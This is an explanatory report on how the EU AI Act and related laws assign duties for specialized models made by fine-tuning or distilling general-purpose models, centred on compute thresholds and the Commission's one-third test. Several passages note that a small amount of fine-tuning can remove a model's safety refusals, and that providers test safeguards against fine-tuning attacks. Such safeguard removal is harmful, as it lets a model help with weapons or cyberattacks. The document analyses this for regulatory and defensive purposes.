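# How AI law treats specialized hazardous models made by fine-tuning or distilling general-purpose models

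## How a general model becomes a specialist, and what regulators count

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software or answering questions about chemistry. Anyone with access to one can train it further, or train another model on its outputs, until the resulting model does well in a single narrow field. Most of these specialized models are useful and raise no particular concern. Computer security and biology are harder cases, because a model that helps engineers find weaknesses in software can also help criminals find them, and a model that helps biologists design proteins may help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

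Current laws on advanced AI deal mainly with general models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the developers of the largest models, and a federal bill is before Congress. These rules rely heavily on the amount of computation used to train a model. This approach works poorly for specialized models, because making one usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

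### From base model to specialist

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition of a model as an architecture and a large set of trained numbers, called parameters or weights. The paper defines a system as the model plus the components around it, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs.

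Nearly all of the work happens in pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. When someone uses the resulting general model to make another model, the general model is the base model. The new model, made from the base model's weights or outputs, is a derivative.

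A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" only for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Filters and account bans that run on the developer's servers do not constrain someone who turns a downloaded model into a specialist, and the developer cannot recall the file. Advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

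Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It comes in several forms, which developers often combine:

- Continued pre-training repeats the original exercise of predicting the next token, on a large body of text from one field, such as medical papers or security bulletins.
- Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples, typically questions paired with good answers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the case of CoCounsel, a legal assistant for which lawyers and engineers refined about 30,000 legal questions over six months.
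- Reinforcement learning has the model produce attempts and rewards the good ones. It suits mathematics and programming especially well, because software can check whether an answer is right.

In each of these, the developer also chooses which weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The adapter can be distributed as a small separate file that does nothing without the base model, so it fits awkwardly under any law that regulates "models".

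Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning preserves the base model's internal representations, while distillation transfers the teacher's input-output behaviour to a student that is typically much smaller and works differently inside. The student's developer needs access to the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

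Some students start from random numbers and inherit no weights from an earlier model. Others start from the weights of an existing open model, which the developer then fine-tunes on the teacher's answers. These students get their starting weights from one model and their behaviour from another, often made by a different company. The starting point matters in law because a statute about "modifying" a model may cover a student's link to the company that supplied its weights but not its link to the teacher.

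### Counting the compute

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For the usual kind of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training algorithm works backwards from the error to correct the weights.

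Training a base model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If a small firm then fine-tunes all the model's weights on 10 billion tokens from one field, that takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute fraction is the compute of the modification divided by the compute of the base model, which here is 0.1%. Because the number of parameters is the same in both runs, the fraction equals the ratio of the two token counts.

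Training costs scale in the same way. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, at what they call an optimistic price. At that rate, chip rental would cost roughly $420,000 for the base model in the example and roughly $420 for the specialist. These figures exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

In practice, the fraction is often larger than 0.1% but still small. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14%, and one small robotics model reached 200%. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) made what they call an educated guess for Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They put supervised fine-tuning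 at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP and pre-training at 3.8 × 10^25, which is again about 1%. The share may be growing. The same study reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. Dividing that by the other 80% gives a compute fraction of 25%.

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, where producing the attempts can take more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training steps would miss almost all of the computation.

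Choices about what to include matter even more for derivatives. In the EU, a model's cumulative compute can place it in the Act's strictest class. The Commission's annex says to include the compute used to train any weights the model inherited and to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer discarded. The compute used to train a distillation teacher need not be included. If a student starts from an open model's weights, its total therefore includes all of that model's cumulative compute. Starting from random weights avoids adding any earlier model's training compute, but the student will usually need far more training of its own.

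### Why a little training goes a long way

Fine-tuning with only 0.1% or 1% of the compute used to train the base model can greatly change what the model can do in a single field, though it may barely change its general abilities. The change can be large because the base model already has most of the knowledge and skill. A model trained on a good part of the internet has already processed a great deal of chemistry, computer code and medicine. Fine-tuning trains it to select the relevant knowledge and use it in the right form, and adds some detail.

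Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training, using about 2% of the original compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. This is one benchmark, and the same study warns that small models seem to lack the flexibility across subjects that larger ones have. Heim and Koessler report a broader estimate that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They doubt, however, that such improvements will let a model skip several generations and match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. These findings suggest that the base model roughly limits how capable a specialist can become, and that a small amount of extra training can bring the specialist considerably closer to that limit.

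Removing hazardous knowledge from the pre-training data makes it harder to add through fine-tuning, which supports the view that this knowledge comes from pre-training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which filtering out biohazard-related text made a model over ten times more resistant to acquiring those capabilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added after pre-training did. The best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model have resisted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers also train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is itself a small amount of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can reverse it.

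### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators who want to examine powerful models before release need a way to identify them in advance. Risk is hard to measure and capability tests require a finished model, but compute can be estimated before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that developers must make this estimate anyway, because large runs cost so much. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross a threshold. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips can see how heavily a customer used them without seeing the model. Because training cost rises with compute, a high threshold also spares small firms. The Commission's reason is that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

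The thresholds serve different purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, more than 10^23 FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning capabilities like those of the most advanced models, and adds duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The American state laws start at 10^26 FLOP. The base model in the worked example, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would count as general-purpose in the EU but would fall well below the two higher thresholds.

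Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler explain that it correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They therefore recommend using compute thresholds only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues think thresholds are best used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses after training to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches an obligation to this computation. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model among the ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold.

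For specialized models, the main difficulty is whether fine-tuning compute should count at all. Under the AI Act's recitals, it should. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training compute, because the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would burden a very large number of downstream developers. Erben and colleagues would count fine-tuning in principle but let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. Both proposals are sensible for the company that trained the base model, whose total hardly changes, but they are much less helpful for a derivative model, because all its differences from the base model come from that small amount of additional compute.

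An obvious response is to lower the threshold for dangerous fields, as the United States briefly did. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so the threshold would cover a great many developers, and data quality matters much more than compute to what these tools can do.

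### Three questions about any derivative

A regulator or court must decide whether a derivative model is itself regulated, who is legally responsible for it, and what obligations the original developer still has.

Whether the derivative is a regulated model depends partly on which training compute is counted. The specialist in the worked example has 6 × 10^20 FLOP if only the new training counts, which is far below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but just over 6 × 10^23, above the threshold, if the training behind its inherited weights counts too. The range of tasks the model does well also matters. In the Commission's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. But a language model fine-tuned for security work may still write essays and translate French, so its developer could not simply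 call it narrow.

Legal responsibility for a specialized model depends on who made which changes. The EU indicates that a modifier takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, far above the 0.1% in the example. Other disputes depend on whether someone changed the model or only the system around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court did not fault the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

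The original developer's position is the least settled. It may have published the weights years earlier and know nothing about the derivative. Even if a modifier becomes a provider, both it and the original developer may have duties, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If no modifier becomes a provider, the original developer may be the only party with duties under the general-purpose rules. Those duties concern the model it released, which may behave quite differently from the derivative that caused the harm.

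## The European Commission's one-third test

The European Commission decides who is responsible for a fine-tuned model mainly by a rule of thumb about compute. A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of that compute, so the maker of a typical specialized model has no duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

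The rule comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before those duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later edition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 text, so these dates are probably mistakes.

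### What counts as a significant change

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says people may modify or fine-tune these models into new ones. Recital 109 adds that a modifier's duties should extend only to the modification, but neither recital says when a modifier becomes a provider. An earlier question-and-answer document, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications" because many organisations and individuals fine-tune others' models.

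The Commission based its approach on EU product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, authorities can treat a product as new after important changes "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". By analogy, the Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly.

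A significant change in any one of the three is enough. A modification that left a model's general abilities alone but made it much better at breaking into networks could therefore meet the standard. Purpose, which appears in the Blue Guide's list, is missing from the Commission's. Turning a general assistant into a tool for malware analysts plainly gives it a new purpose, but that alone does not make the modifier a provider of the model. (Purpose does matter under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems.)

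The standard applies only to a modifier who is distinct from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which makes it less clear who the modifier is, because the customer supplies the data but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission treats control over the weights as a potentially important factor in deciding who made the modification, so a specialized model made this way may count as the developer's own work. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own machines is clearly a downstream modifier, but the provider rules apply only if they place the result on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge.

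### The one-third criterion and its fallback

Whether a change is significant is hard to judge from outside, so the Commission added what it calls an indicative criterion. A modifier counts as a provider when

C_mod > C_base / 3

where C_mod is the training compute of the modification and C_base is the training compute of the original model. In the terms used earlier, the compute fraction must exceed one third.

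Training compute for a model with systemic risk is the cumulative figure described earlier, while for other models it includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Read literally, this narrower definition seems to exclude the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but the Commission gives no example that settles the point.

A modifier can estimate its own side of the comparison fairly easily from its use of chips. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the draft on which the public commented in spring 2025, sets out the formula:

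C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the run achieves. The base model's figure is harder to get. The final guidelines accept any estimation method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement.

Sometimes the original developer has not disclosed the model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

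### Two worked examples

The base model in the earlier example, with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Someone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, full fine-tuning would pass this threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens. The specialist model in that example was fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens, so it would have needed over 300 times as much training to reach the threshold.

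If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, 64 chips would need about three months to perform 2 × 10^23 operations. Renting them at the price Heim and Koessler assumed would cost around $140,000. A modest company could afford this, but few specialized models need nearly that much computation. The 30% margin also makes the threshold less precise than it looks. If the true figure for the base model is anywhere between 4.2 × 10^23 and 7.8 × 10^23, the true threshold is between 1.4 × 10^23 and 2.6 × 10^23.

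For a much larger base model, with systemic risk and 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if the modifier knows the base model's training compute. This is more compute than the American state laws require to treat a model as a frontier model in its own right. It would cost about $117 million at the same rental price.

If the modifier neither knows the base model's training compute nor can estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is one-fiftieth of the threshold when the compute is known, and 0.67% of the base model's compute. An ordinary fine-tune at 1% of the base model's compute would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that knows the base model's compute could do this fine-tune without becoming a provider, while an equally careful firm that can neither learn nor estimate it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

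For a model with systemic risk, the gap is the base model's compute, C_base, divided by 10^25, so it disappears for a model that just reaches the threshold and widens as C_base increases. For other general-purpose models, the gap is C_base divided by 10^23, which is six in the first example and approaches a hundred for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold.

The low fallback values are defensible because they are about the lowest that the one-third line could normally be for each class of model. A modifier below the fallback can therefore be fairly confident of being below the true line as well. But the low values also mean that when a developer doesn't disclose its compute, its downstream users can face heavier duties.

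The problem mostly concerns open-weight models whose developers disclose little about training. The formula needs both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and someone who downloads such a model can count only the parameters. Outside estimates may help. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold. A modifier who could find a credible estimate would struggle to claim that no estimate was possible.

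### Why the line is relative

The Commission set the criterion because it expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that authorities and companies building on the model would want documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and on summarising training content relevant. Where the base model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk.

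The guidelines present all this as an expectation. Their section on modifiers cites no experiment showing that models change markedly when modified with a third of the original training compute, or that they change little when modified with a tenth.

The Commission wanted a relative threshold in order to treat large and small models equally. The compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters. Under a fixed threshold, someone who modified a large model would therefore become a provider after using far less data than someone who modified a small one. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

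This argument supports a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but the actual threshold also rises with the amount of data used to train the base model. With full fine-tuning, the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If two models have 10 billion parameters each, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, a modifier can train the first on 1 trillion new tokens before reaching the threshold, and the second on 5 trillion. The Commission does not explain why the threshold should be five times higher for the second model. The guidelines offer no evidence for one possible justification, the empirical claim that a model with more training takes more to change.

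The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It says the criterion is mainly meant for the future, when modifiers may use more compute. The figures in the previous section support the view that few modifications meet it now. Even the 25% for DeepSeek's R1 would be below one third, and DeepSeek was further training its own model.

### What the April draft proposed

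The consultation draft of April 2025 would have covered many more modifiers. It set fixed thresholds of about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP for one set of duties and about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. The lower threshold was a third of the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission later raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP, after concluding that the smaller models among its reference examples were non-commercial research projects and unrepresentative.

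| Base model | April 2025 draft | Final text, base compute known | Final text, base compute neither known nor estimable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^21 for general duties; 3.3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The threshold for the smaller model rose sixtyfold between the draft and the final text. The final text keeps the draft's systemic-risk threshold as the fallback for the larger model.

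The draft also shows what the Commission disliked about fixed thresholds. A modifier would have reached the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, after training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 56 billion tokens, but after only 1.4 billion tokens on a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred times that threshold. An outside firm that did the same amount of fine-tuning would have had to document it under the draft, but would be far below the final text's threshold, which for this model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

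The EU AI Office had proposed a second way for a modifier to take on systemic-risk duties. If training the base model took less than 10^25 FLOP but the base and the modification together took more, a modifier who knew or should have known the base model's compute would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so.

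The final section on modifiers omits this route. Suppose a base model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification used only 22% of the base model's compute. If the Commission applied its criterion mechanically, neither company would have to assess the result. The gap is small for a single modification because it arises only when the base model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A chain of modifications by different firms could widen it. Open-weight models often develop this way, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up successive changes.

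In the draft, the AI Office also wrote that it assumed no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The final text drops this sentence. The assumption would be hard to defend for models specialized in biology or cyber operations, because a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals.

### Duties above the line

For most base models, a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold takes on fairly light duties. The modifier must document the modification for authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, but both need to cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Modifiers who publish their models under a genuinely free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation and representative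 requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has capabilities like those of the most advanced models. Its new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The draft specified that the modifier would have to do a new assessment of the whole modified model, using any available information about the original. The final text omits this explanation but still imposes the full set of duties.

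A modifier may argue in its notification that the model does not have such capabilities, for example by submitting benchmark results. This argument might succeed for a specialized model that has lost much of its general ability. The Commission will not accept an argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption from them.

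It is slightly unclear whether the modified model counts as a new model. Clifford Chance (2025) observes that the Commission seems to avoid expressly calling it one. This affects models released before 2 August 2025, whose original providers have until August 2027 to comply. In the firm's reading, anyone who significantly changes such a model after August 2025 must still comply immediately for the modified version. The modifier could then need information that the original provider does not yet have to supply. The compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, list this among the questions that businesses still cannot answer.

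### Specialists made by the original provider

None of these compute thresholds applies when the original provider makes the specialized model itself. Under the final guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this includes fine-tuning for specialization, however much compute the provider uses.

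This was another change from the draft, under which a provider's own modification could have become a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The Commission says it interpreted "model" broadly because developers' work is now so interlinked, for example through distilling models or merging their weights, that it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

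This means the provider doesn't need a separate set of documents for each version, but its existing duties also cover the specialized version. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continuously assess and mitigate that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. A company that released a cybersecurity edition of such a model would have to consider what the edition made possible, even if producing it had taken 0.1% of the original compute.

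If the same model's weights were open, an outside firm could download them and apply the same training to the same data. The resulting weights and hazard could be almost identical, but this firm would normally have no duties under the general-purpose rules.

The difference is partly justified because the original provider is better placed to bear the duties. It knows how the model was trained and already has staff and procedures for assessing it, while a small firm may lack both. But this does not show that the outside firm's version is less dangerous.

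### When a model is too narrow

A specialized model can also fall outside the rules because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. Such a model is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Besides the speech-transcription model mentioned earlier, the guidelines list hypothetical models for playing chess, forecasting weather, sharpening images and generating music, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. The draft had also stated explicitly that someone who modifies a general-purpose model has no provider duties if the result is no longer general-purpose.

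This probably doesn't exempt most models fine-tuned for biology or cyber operations. In all of the Commission's examples, the developer trains the model specifically for a narrow task rather than specialising a general language model. The Commission addressed fine-tuning more directly in its earlier questions and answers, where it said that a model can display significant generality even if someone fine-tuned it to be particularly good at a specific task or in a specific domain.

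This fits how fine-tuning works. Long training on narrow data can erode a model's other skills, but fine-tuning usually leaves most of them in place, and removing an adapter restores the general model. The definition depends on what the model can do, even if the developer markets it for a single purpose and instructs it to refuse everything else.

In its draft, the Commission gave an example relevant to cybersecurity models, a model trained only on computer code. It suggested that the provider might show that the model was not general-purpose because it could only code. The Commission omitted this example from the final list without giving a reason, and a footnote specifies that it understands "text" to include code. A developer could still argue that a pure coding model is narrow, but can no longer cite an official example.

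There is also no settled way to prove that a model is narrow. In the draft, the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to be reliable criteria for generality. In the final guidelines, the Commission says only that it may consider benchmarks in future. A developer would presumably have to show that its model performs poorly across a wide range of unrelated tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks or pass mark.

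This exclusion does not depend on how hazardous a model is. A model that could only help design dangerous pathogens would fall outside the general-purpose rules because, like a chess program, it is too narrow. The exclusion is therefore most relevant to biology models built for a narrow purpose from the start. A typical fine-tuned language model probably remains general-purpose, but whoever modified it escapes the duties because the modification was too small.

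### Does compute track the change in hazard?

The main objection to the one-third test is that the compute spent on a modification poorly measures how much the modification increases the model's danger. Suppose a group takes an open-weight model with systemic risk and spends 0.1% of its training compute on removing the safety training. The model might then help with requests about biological weapons that it previously refused. The Commission's questions and answers give lower barriers to developing such weapons as an example of systemic risk. This looks like a significant change under the general standard, but the modification uses less than 1/300 of the compute needed to meet the one-third test.

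The test can also be too strict. If a company used 40% of the original compute to teach the same model several more European languages, it would exceed the one-third threshold and take on the full systemic-risk duties, even though the languages might add little to the hazard.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg examine how the AI Act and liability law should treat modified models. They classify the technical ways of modifying a model and the compliance burden of each. They also propose a hybrid legal test for separating substantial from insubstantial modifications, with compute as only one component.

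According to Endal and colleagues' summary of the argument, a modification is substantial when it substantially changes a model's behaviour or risk profile. Hacker and Holweg count fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the core architecture and jailbreaking by manipulating the parameters as substantial. Other changes, such as connecting a model to a company's documents, are likely to be insubstantial if they do not change its risks, architecture, generality or intended purpose.

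This approach would come much closer to covering the specialized models that matter here, since nearly all of them are made by fine-tuning or distillation. But these techniques also produce vast numbers of harmless models, so if every fine-tune made someone a provider, hobbyists and small firms would have to document models that present no particular concern. Assessing each model's risk profile would avoid that, but someone would have to do the assessments. A criminal group would not file documentation under either test.

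Critics who aren't focused on fine-tuning also have doubts about compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for estimating a model's risk. A lobbying paper on the draft, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now because companies can track it, but also asks for an alternative based on capabilities.

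The Commission had a more direct alternative, which was to judge a modified model by changes in its behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. One is to test the original and modified versions and compare their capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to rely on proxies, such as the compute and data used for the modification.

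Pacchiardi and colleagues, outside experts for the Commission, found it difficult to say how much a model's behaviour should have to change for it to count as new. They recommended experiments to establish whether the proxies, including the one the Commission adopted, predict such change. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the study belongs to a series whose underlying expert work informed the guidelines.

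The Commission's reasons for using compute are mostly the practical ones that favour compute thresholds in general. They are good reasons for using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but weaker reasons for using it to decide who has any duties at all.

The Commission's best argument concerns foresight. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, this implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should cover them in its own risk assessment. This makes sense for an open-weight model with systemic risk, because the provider can expect someone to try to remove the refusals. But it works only if the original provider had to make such an assessment. The provider of a model below the systemic-risk threshold usually did not, so relying on the original provider's assessment gives no protection when specialized models are built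 on these smaller models.

### Room to act below the line

The word "indicative" suggests that the Commission could treat a modifier as a provider even if the modification used far less than a third of the original compute. The standard is significant change, and the guidelines state that case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes one third as a general presumption within that assessment. Endal and colleagues also conclude that other modifications could qualify.

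Other parts of the text suggest that the one-third threshold is firmer. The Commission says that a model below the compute threshold for general-purpose models can exceptionally still qualify as one, but its section on modifiers has no equivalent sentence. The Commission's FAQ goes further, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission presents this as reassurance that most developers can build on existing models without the burden of regulation.

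The FAQ repeats that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment, so it does not rule out action below the one-third threshold. The Commission could argue that a small modification which removed a model's safeguards had significantly changed its systemic risk. But a company facing a fine for a 1% modification would quote the FAQ in its defence, and the Court of Justice would have to decide how much weight to give the FAQ's assurance. The Commission would have a stronger case if it first revised the guidelines, which it has reserved the right to do.

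The AI Office has since issued another FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ says obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. Both factors leave more room for judgement than a single ratio.

For now, Endal and colleagues describe two ways businesses can respond. A cautious firm can document every modification as though it might become a provider. A more pragmatic firm can assume it has none of a provider's duties unless it crosses the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risks. A firm that fine-tunes a model specifically to find and exploit software vulnerabilities would struggle to rely on the pragmatic approach, even if it used only 0.1% of the original compute, because its fine-tuning is meant to change the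 model's behaviour.

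## What EU law still asks of the original developer

If a modifier uses less than a third of the base model's training compute, the original developer is normally the only company with duties under the general-purpose rules. If the base model has systemic risk, its provider must assess what others could do with it, including fine-tuning it into something more dangerous. The provider of a smaller base model has no such duty, so a hazardous specialized model built from it can reach the public without anyone being required to assess the risks of either model.

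### Assessing modifications in advance

Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Publishing the weights under an open-source licence does not exempt providers from these duties.

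The article does not mention modification by outsiders. It covers risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, and it is debatable whether an outsider's fine-tuning counts as "use". The best guide is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted to help providers comply. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic risk.

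Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code's definition of a model includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with few or no safeguards, and a signatory must generally consider the risk from all of them together. Every signatory must examine the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large-scale cyberattacks. When it tests for these risks, it must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. If the case for release depends on safeguards, the signatory must also test whether they survive fine-tuning attacks.

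A provider could hardly meet these requirements without also testing modified versions of the model it intends to release. For a base model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modification using 0.1% as much compute would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $350,000 in chip rental at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. Many criminal groups and most states could afford that, so the provider should treat such a modification as foreseeable, and make and test one itself. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models.

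The provider has considerable discretion because it writes its own misuse scenarios and defines its own levels of acceptable risk. If its scenarios include only amateurs, its assessment needs to match only what amateurs could do. The Code limits this discretion by requiring state-of-the-art methods and a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment. The EU AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, also receives the provider's reasoning and can challenge it.

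No provider can test every specialized model that someone might build. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it unlikely that original developers could predict or address the risks of all potential modifications. For instance, a laboratory could train a model on unpublished experimental data, giving it knowledge that the original developer had no means of testing. The duty is more realistic for modifications such as removing refusals or training on public data, since the provider can make these changes itself.

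### Before and after the weights are public

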